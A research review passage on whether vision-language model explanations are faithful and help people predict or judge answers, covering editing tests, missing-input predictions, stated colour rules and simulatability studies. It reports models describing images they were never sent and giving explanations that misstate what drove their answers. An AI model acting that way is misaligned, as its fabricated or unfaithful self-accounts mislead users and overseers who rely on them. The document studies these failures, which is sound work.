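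Similar attributions are at best a necessary condition for faithfulness, as Ambsdorf illustrates with two small programs. Both receive two numbers and ignore the first. One returns the second number, while the other returns 1 if the second number isn't zero and −1 if it is. Any attribution method should give identical scores for both programs, even though they compute different things.

### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

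In the test by Ding and colleagues, a VLM answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then picks out up to two visual details that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes them one after the other. Software checks that each change is mostly confined to the right part of the picture, and the VLM answers and explains again.

In one example, a VLM identifies a racket and cites its strings as the reason. When the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the VLM gives the same answer and still cites the strings. The answer doesn't always have to change, though. If the VLM identified a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, it can still call it a car after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them.

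A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the edited image. An edit earns one point if both fit and none otherwise. The researchers chose 300 image-question pairs: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial relations.

| Model | Answer fits (first edit) | Explanation fits (first edit) | Both fit (all edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
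| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The 95 percent intervals for the last column extend about 0.05 or 0.06 in each direction, so the order of neighboring models is unreliable. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model for extracting the details and judging the replies. The judging seems sound, since two people agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits and the automatic score matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88. All six models did worst on spatial relations, with scores between 0.22 and 0.43.

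It is less clear that a low score means the explanations are unfaithful. In the racket example, a VLM that fails to notice the edit will still report strings. If it also used those imagined strings to reach its answer, its explanation is faithful but lacks visual fidelity. Ding and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that the model either misunderstood the image or relied on what it had learned about rackets. The spatial questions, which are hard for VLMs anyway, probably contain many failures of this kind.

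An unfaithful explanation can also score well. The network that names the main color of any picture might explain its answer with "because the flower's petals are yellow". If the petals fill most of the photograph and an editor turns them red, the network will answer "red", and a competent explanation generator will add that the petals are red. The network passes because both outputs fit the new picture, although its answer never depended on detecting a flower. Editing the background would expose the shortcut, but this test edits only what the explanation mentions.

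### Predicting the effect of a missing input

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) avoids image editing by removing a whole input. The researchers give a model only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The model has to state the film's genres, predict its answer with the poster added, and say whether the summary alone is enough to answer. The researchers then supply the poster and compare the new answer with the prediction.

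They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models on four tasks. Besides the films, there were two kinds of mathematical problem, each available as text and as a picture with the same content, and 55 driving questions in which the six camera views were split into two sets of three. Ten models, four tasks and two possible missing halves make 80 settings. The table gives the median for each task:

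| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes | Changed answers that the model had flagged as lacking evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, the missing half changed no answers at all.

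This count is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Javadov and colleagues asked for one specific answer rather than the chance of a change. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of keeping its answer, and no single alternative has more than a 20 percent chance. The best prediction is then "no change", even though a change is more likely than not. Even a model with perfect estimates of these chances would therefore predict too few changes. The problem is worse in the film task, where adding one genre to the list counts as a change. Counting only larger differences between the lists lowered the median from 70.1 to 62.9 percent, so strict scoring explains only a little of the gap.

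The wording of the prompt matters more. The original prompt told models that repeating their answer was the expected response if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers retested two models without this hint, the median share of predicted changes in the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent. Across all the alternative wordings, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 settings.

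The statements about missing evidence are easier to interpret, because a model can say that its evidence is insufficient without guessing the new answer. In the film task, the models rarely said this, and their answers changed only slightly more often when they did (a median of 77.6 percent of cases, compared with a median of 70.1 percent overall). The warnings were far more informative in the driving task, where the answer changed in a median of 100 percent of the cases in which a model had said it needed more, compared with 28.7 percent overall. On the mathematical problems, a model could reasonably say that one version was enough, since both contain the same information. Its answer still changed because it could not read both versions equally well, a limitation it did not report.

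Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both halves and asked what they would have answered from each half alone. For the films, the models' replies implied that the text alone would have been enough in 48.8 percent of cases, but in only 25.5 percent did the text actually reproduce the answer given with both halves while the poster did not. The replies implied that neither half would have been enough in 14.3 percent of cases, but the actual figure was 38.0 percent.

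The driving questions come with human annotations of which cameras show the evidence. When a model's explanation singled out one set of cameras, that set matched the annotation 97.3 percent of the time. When the model's behavior singled out one set, it matched 86.9 percent of the time. The explanations were therefore closer than the behavior to the reasons a person would give. This would be expected if the explanations describe where the evidence is rather than which evidence the model used, but the experiment doesn't prove that they do.

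### Stating a rule for "red" and breaking it

A model can also state a general rule that its answers should follow. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs what share of an object's pixels must be a given color for the object to count as that color. They then showed the models line drawings with 0 to 100 percent of the area colored in and asked, for example, "What color is the apple in the image?" If a model's threshold is 50 percent and the apple is 20 percent red, the model should answer "white".

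Some drawings showed objects in their usual color, such as a red ant, and some in an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. Others were plain shapes, which have no usual color. According to Nemitz and colleagues, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 percent of cases when objects had a strong expected color. This figure seems to describe only the partly colored drawings on which it did worst, because it followed its rule close to 100 percent of the time at both ends of the range of coloring and about 40 percent of the time in the middle. Averaged over the range, its answers differed from perfect compliance by about 25 percentage points for objects in their usual color and 12 points for shapes.

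When the models broke their rules, they usually named a color when too little of the drawing was colored. All five models called most objects by their usual color, such as "red" or "yellow", when only 20 percent of the area had that color. Four of them named the object's usual color for 15 to 25 percent of completely white drawings, but never named a color for white shapes. The models still obeyed their rules less often for objects than for shapes when the researchers compared drawings with similar amounts of visible color, to account for the extra dark lines in drawings of objects. The difference was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 points for the others.

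Models that could see the drawing when they stated their rule gave higher thresholds for more heavily colored drawings. For objects in their usual color, Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30 percent for white drawings to over 60 percent for fully colored ones. The threshold did not depend on the drawing when models stated the rule before receiving it.

Claude Opus 4.6, the most compliant of the five models, gave thresholds of 30, 30, 75 and 65 percent for calling an apple red, depending on how the researchers arranged the questions. The apple was 10 percent red. In one arrangement, the model set the threshold at 30 percent, estimated that 15 to 25 percent of the apple was red, described it as "predominantly white", and then answered "red".

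### Whether people follow their own rules

Nemitz and colleagues gave the same task to 173 people, who each judged 90 drawings, and concluded that people are faithful to their rules while VLMs are not. Their own figures make this hard to accept as stated:

| When people stated their rule | Stated threshold | Threshold they applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | 26% |

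People said that about half or more of an object should be colored before they name the color, but they started naming it at about a quarter or a third. The rate at which they followed their own stated rules fell to about 30 percent for half-colored drawings, lower than GPT-5-mini's worst result.

The researchers attribute this to people misjudging quantity. Earlier studies found that people overestimate how much of a scene a color covers, so someone who sincerely applies a 60 percent rule might think a drawing has reached 60 percent when it has only reached 33. But the bias they cite is 10 to 20 percent, which is too small to close that gap. If the figure means percentage points, a drawing that is 33 percent colored would look 43 to 53 percent colored. If it means a percentage of the true amount, the drawing would look at most 40 percent colored. The experiment doesn't settle the matter,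 because the researchers didn't ask participants to estimate how much of these drawings was colored.

The researchers asked the VLMs for estimates, and three of the five, including GPT-5, tended to overestimate. If overestimation excuses people, it should also excuse at least some of what these three models did, but not what GPT-5-mini did, because its estimates were close to the true values.

Nemitz and colleagues also report that people were more than 80 percent faithful when measured against the thresholds they applied. But a threshold calculated from someone's answers will fit those answers well. The high figure shows that people put the threshold in roughly the same place each time, not that the rule they stated described where it was. A model with a fixed habit could score just as well whatever rule it stated.

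The stated and applied thresholds were both higher for the group that stated its rule first, which suggests that stating a rule made people somewhat stricter. But the group that stated its rule last can't have been following that statement while answering. Its members were describing judgments they had just made, yet the threshold they reported was about twice the one they had used, which is an inaccurate self-explanation by the standard the study applies to VLMs.

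People do differ from the models in how expectations affect them. People set about the same threshold for a red apple, a blue strawberry and a yellow pentagon, and after the correction for dark lines their obedience differed by only about two points between objects and shapes. They misreported their threshold, but someone who knew the size of the error could correct for it. No single correction would work for GPT-5-mini, because the size of its error depends on what the drawing shows.

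### Explanations of pictures that were never sent

A VLM can write an explanation full of visual detail without seeing an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without an image. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

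Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given. This differs from a hallucination, which adds a false detail to a real image. The answer that accompanies a mirage may still be correct. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the images were removed. Some of this is luck, since one of the benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, but the models' explanations didn't present these answers as guesses. They described an image from which the chosen answer would follow.

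The researchers then trained a small language model with no image input on questions and answers about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average on held-out questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. GPT-2 had already produced plausible visual reasons without image input, on a smaller scale. Now the same model gives both the answer and the explanation, and a user whose upload has failed may not find out.

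VLMs can use the pictures they receive. Asadi and colleagues removed from a benchmark of college-level questions every item that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 67.1 percent of the remaining questions right, so it must have used them. But detailed visual descriptions are poor evidence that a model based its answer on the picture, because the same model can also write them without an image, as it does in mirages.

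Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured how much models use a picture that is present. They calculated a Shapley value φ for every piece of text and every patch of the image. This is the average change in the output's probability when that piece joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. The share of the text is then

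text share = Σ|φ| over the text / Σ|φ| over text and image

When four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters answered VQA questions, the text share was 85 to 97 percent. When they explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and task. The drop was larger when the models reasoned before answering than when they explained afterward. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely uses the image to answer would use it more to explain an answer it has already given.

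One possible reason the explanations used the image more than the answers did is that the model writes a new description of the picture to fit its answer. But a faithful explanation might also need more from the image than the answer did. A person can recognize surfing at a glance, then look again to explain how they knew. A large text share doesn't mean that the image was irrelevant, because the question determines what kind of answer is possible, while a small part of the picture may decide between "red" and "yellow". The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, showed a smaller difference between answers and explanations than the others.

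### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank also question whether tests that edit inputs measure faithfulness at all. They first made the argument about language models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). Such tests compare what a model writes before and after a change to its input, but they don't examine how it produced either text. A model could reach its answer one way, compose its explanation another way, and still pass if the two happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call these self-consistency tests.

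The objection is valid for models that pass. The network that names the main color passes Ding and colleagues' test even though its explanation is false, and no number of similar edits would reveal this. Ding and colleagues accept this limit, and Javadov and colleagues say they make no claim about internal computation.

It is a weaker defense of models that fail. A model's internal computation produces its behavior, so an explanation that is wrong about how the answer depends on the input is also wrong about the computation. If a model says that the plot summary settles a film's genre, but the poster then changes its answer, no discovery about its inner workings could make the statement true. But a failed prediction counts against an explanation only if the explanation implied it. Javadov and colleagues ask for the prediction directly, so their test gives the clearest failures of the three,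 apart from the problem of asking for a single answer. Ding and colleagues have to infer the prediction from ordinary sentences, and the model may not have detected the edit. Nemitz and colleagues get an explicit rule, but a rule stated in advance is closer to a promise than to an account of how the model reached a particular answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank also found that older editing tests often gave scores of either 0 or 100 percent on open-ended VQA questions, largely because it is hard to decide whether two free-form answers mean the same thing. For example, one model first placed a horse "on the sidewalk" and, after an edit, at a "city intersection", which was more accurate. It is unclear whether this counts as a different answer. The tests of 2026 reduce this problem by using a judge that people have checked or by restricting the possible answers.

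Their own alternative, CC-SHAP, compares the Shapley values of the inputs for the answer with those for the explanation, without needing edits designed to mislead the model. Scores range from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Three of the four VLMs had negative scores when choosing between a true and a false caption, while three of the four had positive scores on open-ended VQA. A model's score can therefore depend on the type of task.

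CC-SHAP is more informative than a comparison of two sentences, since it can detect that a model used different inputs for its answer and its explanation. But the same objection applies, because Shapley values also come from removing inputs and recording what happens to the output. Ambsdorf's two programs would get identical values while computing different things. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the model may need extra details to put its reason into words. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure gives limited insight into a model's internal workings, and they too call it a measure of self-consistency.

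*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks inside the network for signs of mirage-like replies. It compares a model's replies to the same question with and without the image, and uses the comparison to label the reply given with the image as mirage-like or not. It then tests whether a probe can read this label from the model's internal representations. The label still comes from behavior, since nobody can directly observe a mirage when there is a real picture. Even if a probe can read the label, the model may not use that information when it writes its answer. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the internal representation and see whether the answer changes.

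## Whether explanations help people predict a VQA model

An accurate account of what a model relied on should help people predict what it will do next. Researchers test this by asking people to predict a model's answers, giving explanations to only some of them, and comparing how often each group is right. How well people with the explanation can predict the answers is called simulatability.

### Seven questions and fifty examples

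In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on VQA, collecting 28,000 predictions from 280 online workers. Their model was an attention network that chose among 1,000 answers. Each worker saw one question with 100 different images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. The seven questions included "Is it raining?", "What room is this?" and "How many people are there?"

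Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, while others had to pick its exact answer from the list of 1,000. Nobody saw the model's answer before predicting. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) point out in *It Takes Two to Tango*, an earlier version of the study, that anyone who knew the answer could check it against the picture. During training, some workers learned after each prediction what the model had answered or whether it had been right. Nobody got this feedback during the test.

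For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired the questions with random images. Earlier work had found that the question doesn't fit the image in about 79 percent of such pairs, but the model had to answer anyway. When it was asked what the people were doing in a picture without people, the model seemed to name something people might do there.

| | Will the model be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
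|---|---|---|
| Always making the same prediction ("right" or "no") | 58.29% | 13.4% |
| Always giving the model's favorite answer to that question | | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Fifty examples with feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer by almost 30 percentage points. These workers also did much better than they could have by memorizing the model's most common answer to their question, so they must have learned something about how its answers depended on the image. They noticed, for example, that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and bases its counts of people on the rough layout of the scene.

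Other workers also saw one of three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of its attention over the image and the question, or a Grad-CAM heatmap for its top answer. The researchers tried each explanation with feedback, without feedback, and with feedback only during training. None of these combinations made a statistically significant difference on either task.

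The 2017 version also found that people start out too optimistic about a model. Workers who had never seen the model in action expected it to answer 75.46 percent of questions correctly, but it answered only 61.52 percent correctly. They often expected it to count correctly, but VQA models of the time counted badly.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried training workers on groups of 4 to 16 images for which the model gave the same answer. This made the answer easier to guess during training (68.7 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for single images). But on single test images, these workers scored 41.6 percent, about ten points below those who had trained on single images. Workers could easily see what the images in a group had in common, but apparently found it harder to learn which details of a single image matter.

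### What the null result leaves open

The study makes it very unlikely that these explanations help as much as feedback does, but it could have missed a smaller effect. In the 2017 version, two workers did each combination of question, task and condition, which makes 14 workers and 700 test predictions per condition. The 2018 paper gives the same scores for workers with and without feedback, so it probably compares groups of about this size. If two groups are right about 75 percent of the time, the standard error of the difference between them is

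√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 700) ≈ 0.023

An explanation would therefore have had to change the workers' accuracy by about 4.5 points for the effect to be statistically significant. The real threshold is higher, because one person's 50 predictions are not independent. Several later studies report effects of three to seven points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

The study also used only seven questions, and its design may have favored feedback. A worker who sees the same question 100 times can learn how the model tends to answer it and has little need for a heatmap. Past answers would help less if the question changed each time.

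The researchers didn't measure whether their heatmaps were faithful. If the maps misrepresented the model, we can't infer anything about faithful explanations from their failure to help. But even a perfectly faithful heatmap may be of little use for this task, because it shows where the relevant evidence is but not how the model interprets it. A bright spot on an umbrella doesn't show whether the model will answer "red" or "black". The map should help most when the model relies on the wrong part of the image, such as a red car in a picture without an umbrella.

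To put the workers' scores in perspective, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether the model would be right:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Its confidence in its top five answers | 61.43% |
| The question and general image features | 65% |
| The question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| The probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

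The second row suggests a simple reason why the bar charts didn't help. Even a trained classifier could extract very little information from the top five confidences, and it did slightly worse than workers who had no feedback or explanation.

The Grad-CAM result suggests that the maps contained information about failures that people did not extract. Workers who saw explanations but got no feedback did not significantly improve on 62.66 percent, far below the classifier's 73.14 percent. But these workers could not find out which kinds of map go with errors, while the classifier learned from roughly 81,000 examples. Workers who got feedback scored 75.75 percent without any map, so they may already have learned from the pictures whatever they could have learned from the maps.

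It is also unclear how much of the 73.14 percent came from the maps, since there is no score for a classifier that received only the question. The test set has 350 images, so the lead over the classifier with general image features is about 28 images. Even a map that predicts errors isn't necessarily faithful.

### Heatmaps in later studies

Some later experiments did find that explanations help. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) had 90 people predict in 10,513 trials whether a VQA model would answer correctly. They left out yes/no and counting questions. A control group of 15 saw no explanations. Five other groups of 15 saw attention maps, attention maps they could redraw, highlighted objects, labeled boxes combined with object relations and text, or all of these. Everyone learned the model's answer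 after each prediction.

All the explanation groups predicted more accurately overall than the control group (p = 0.0001). The improvement was significant when the model was wrong, but not when it was right (p = 0.061). These p-values are probably too small, because they come from a chi-squared test, which treats every trial as independent, even though each group's trials came from only 15 people. The explanation groups may also have predicted better because they spent more time on each trial. In one-hour sessions, people in the control group finished about 275 trials each, while those in the explanation groups finished between 56 and 122. Some of the extra time went into rating the explanations, but people may also have looked longer at the pictures.

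Some of these explanations could not have been very faithful. The highlighted objects came from an image encoder that the VQA model did not use for its answers, and the labeled boxes and descriptions came from human annotations of the pictures, selected according to the model's attention. If they helped, they may have done so by drawing people's attention to what was in the picture. People's ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations helped. People predicted better with explanations they had rated as more helpful when the model was right, but worse when it was wrong.

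*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) had participants learn which kinds of question a model is good at. They went through 25 blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a number. After each block, they ranked the four by how well the model had done. The score was the correlation between their rankings and the model's true order of accuracy. Everyone saw the model's top five answers, and half also saw attention maps.

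For an older attention network, the final correlation was 0.757 without maps and 0.805 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). For a newer transformer, it was 0.611 without maps and 0.921 with them, but each group had only ten people, and part of the gap arose because the control group did worse than the one for the older model. The task is also easier than predicting single answers, because people only had to rank four categories, and both models were by far the worst at counting.

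In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) examined why attention maps so often fail to help people predict a VQA model. They found that people expect a correct answer when the map highlights the region a person would look at. This expectation is unreliable because the maps matched human attention almost as well when the model was wrong (average rank correlation 0.31) as when it was right (0.32). For example, a model can attend to the right truck and still call a dump truck a "pickup".

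The researchers therefore added an "error map", which highlights regions that the model is likely to process incorrectly. They combined it with two kinds of attention map, one chosen because it differed most between right and wrong answers and one trained to imitate human attention. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's success or failure:

| Explanation | Model was right | Model was wrong | Overall |
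|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.02% | 49.31% | 57.18% |
| Ordinary attention map | 63.16% | 49.56% | 56.87% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 59.53% | 60.42% | 60.00% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 65.21% | 55.06% | 60.13% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 30 percent, but overall accuracy rose by only three percentage points. With the selected attention map, people spotted more errors partly because they doubted more answers in general, including correct ones. With the human-like map, they did better on both correct and incorrect answers.

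The error map comes from a separate network that predicts whether the VQA model will fail. The map shows which regions led that network to predict a failure, and does not really explain the VQA model itself. The network is right about 70 percent of the time, so people would apparently have done better if the researchers had just told them its prediction.

Ray and colleagues say that they study helpfulness, not faithfulness. As an extreme example of the difference, they made fake attention maps that highlight the center of the picture when the second network predicts a correct answer and random places when it predicts an error. These maps scored 14.51 on the paper's automatic measure of helpfulness, while the best real attention map scored 3.87. The fake maps resemble Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong.

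### Showing people more of the model's behavior

The large effect of feedback suggests explaining a model by showing people what it does with similar inputs. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested something like this with a guessing game in *Can You Explain That?*. A VQA model is given a secret image, and the player asks it questions to pick out that image from five similar ones. Because the model makes mistakes, a good player has to work out which image would lead it to give a particular answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

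The researchers had 69 online workers play 1,469 games, alternating between sessions with and without explanations. Some workers saw attention maps for all five images, some saw the model's answers to five related questions about each image, and some saw both.

| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.92% | 66.67% |
| Answers to related questions | 64.54% | 71.48% |
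| Both | 63.25% | 69.03% |

The related answers helped significantly and the attention maps alone did not. However, the significance tests compare each group with a lenient baseline, the 61.15 percent of games that all workers won in their first session. This makes the gain from related answers 10 points instead of seven. Explanations that independent raters judged wrong made players do worse than they did with none, probably because players then distrusted correct answers.

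The related answers show more of the model's behavior but not why it gave its original answer, so they are barely explanations in the usual sense. If the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a toilet in a picture that only has a bathtub, the player sees the mistake directly, without having to interpret a heatmap.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, compared several ways of choosing such examples. People saw a VQA model's answer to a question about one picture and had to predict whether it would answer the same question correctly about another. Before predicting, most saw two further examples of the model's answers. Some examples were edited versions of the first picture, in which a generative network had painted over an area important or unimportant to the question. The overall score is the average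 of the two columns before it, so always predicting success would give 50 percent.

| Examples shown | Model was right | Model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random pictures and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Other real pictures, same question | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

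The best group beat the group without examples by nearly seven points, but random examples alone gave a gain of more than four. Alipour and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen examples beat random ones, but the edits guided by human attention lead by only 1.5 points. Chance could produce that difference even if all the predictions were independent. However, those edits were the only examples that clearly helped people foresee errors.

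The edits guided by the model's own attention did worse than random examples. If attention showed what the model relied on, removing the most attended area should have been especially revealing. Poor editing can't fully explain the result, because the same network made the edits guided by human attention. In a simpler task, people predicted whether an answer would change after another edit to the same picture. Seeing two edits guided by human attention raised their accuracy from 61.30 to 66.98 percent.

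### Written explanations and a hidden defect

People might find sentences easier to learn from than heatmaps. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations help people discover that a VQA system can't see color. They gave three systems, trained to explain their answers, either a color picture or a grayscale copy. The 160 participants always saw the color version and didn't know that the systems sometimes got a grayscale one. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. All participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognized colors, shapes, materials and the general scene, and how competent it was overall.

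The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly with color images and incorrectly with grayscale ones. They expected the explanations to expose the defect and lower the ratings for color, but all the ratings for the grayscale answers went up. On everyday photographs, the average color rating for one system, NLX-GPT, rose from 1.73 to 2.36, and its overall competence rating from 1.64 to 1.96. The explanations often named colors missing from the system's input, such as the green of trees, because the system could guess them from the context or the question.

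The one partial exception is NLX-GPT on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where explanations raised the rating for shapes by 0.87 points but the rating for colors by only 0.24. People who read the explanations had a somewhat better idea of which ability was missing, even though they overrated the system as a whole. The design also made learning difficult. Each participant saw a mixture of systems and of color and grayscale inputs, so nobody could watch one color-blind system long enough to notice a pattern, as the workers with 50 examples could. Participants rated the systems but did not predict any answers, so the study shows that explanations changed their impressions but doesn't show that their predictions would have been worse.

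### When a language model does the predicting

Most simulatability research in 2026 uses text, and the observer is usually a language model. Using a model lets researchers test thousands of explanations, but it doesn't show that people would benefit from them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model receives a short profile, for example of a heart patient, makes a yes-or-no judgment and explains it. An observer then predicts what the model will say about a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The observers were five other language models, and no people took part. The researchers measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

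normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. All 18 models had positive gains, between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. In plain accuracy, the gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, not much more than in the better VQA studies.

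A plausible explanation might help an observer even if it was unrelated to the model's reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, with the largest drop among the five model families in GPT-5, from 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations to 31.7 percent with the borrowed ones. The researchers see the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be so, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the first model's reasoning.

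For 5 to 15 percent of the predictions, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0 percent.

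In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and language models a model's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation, such as the same question with "some" in place of "all". The human part covered 50 questions answered by GPT-4, with seven variations each. The model's explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models, so this is the most direct evidence that such explanations can help people. But the study used text questions, and the answers came from an older model.

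The weaker of two language-model observers gained about 30 percentage points from explanations, and the stronger one gained about 15, since it already predicted better without them. Some of these gains may come from the observers guessing more often. On one type of variation, the weaker observer was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations. This is worse than a coin flip, which suggests that it often declined to answer.

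The form of an explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared attributions put into words with explanations that the models wrote themselves. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Again, no people made predictions. The table shows the improvement over having no explanation:

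| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Names the most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Quotes the most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's reason, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Naming a single word, as the brightest spot in a question heatmap does, did not help. The long reasoning helped most, but probably in large part because it described the passage. For instance, if it mentioned that the passage never discusses a certain office, the observer could infer that the model would decline to answer a question about that office. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

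In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five language-model observers predict how the models would respond to changed inputs. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones worse at predicting, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers suspect their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. All five observers were language models, so it is unclear whether people would react like the weak observers or the strong ones.

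## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Someone who asks a VQA system whether the milk in a photograph has expired gets an answer, usually with a reason, and has to decide whether to believe it. Unlike the task in the prediction studies, this one doesn't require any knowledge of the model. Anyone who can read the date on the carton can check the answer. An explanation matters most when people can't easily do that, so He and colleagues hid the picture.

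### Judging an answer without its picture

Participants saw a question, an answer from the VLM LLaVA-v1.5-7B and its explanation, and marked the answer as correct, incorrect or "unsure". The study used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark that requires general knowledge, and 100 from VizWiz. Half of the answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. For each dataset and condition, 30 people judged ten answers each, for a total of 300 judgments. A correct judgment earned ten cents, an incorrect one cost ten cents, and "unsure" changed nothing.

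Some participants also saw scores for the explanation. One was visual fidelity, the share of the stated details that a second model, GPT-4o, confirms in the image. The other was contrastiveness, which measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. To compute it, software blanks out any answer options that the explanation mentions. A language model turns each option into a statement, such as "the photo was taken at noon", and another model estimates the probability *p* that the blanked explanation implies it. Then

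contrastiveness = *p*(chosen answer) / Σ *p*(option), summed over all options

The explanation for the wrong answer "noon" mentions a clock but not the time on it, and its visual fidelity is 0.50. It supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57. The product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness is about 0.29.

These are the results for A-OKVQA. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" replies.

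| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Their product | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered false belief by 15.4. But a random number presented as the AI's confidence also lowered false belief by 10 points, so almost any score apparently makes people more cautious. Based on the published percentages, people believed the wrong answer in 91 of 150 judgments without a score, 76 with a random score and 68 with the product. Chance could easily explain the difference between 76 and 68.

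The accuracy figures are better evidence that the product was informative. People were 10.3 points more accurate with the product than with the random score, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors if the judgments were independent. They rejected 13 right answers with the product, compared with 27 with the random score.

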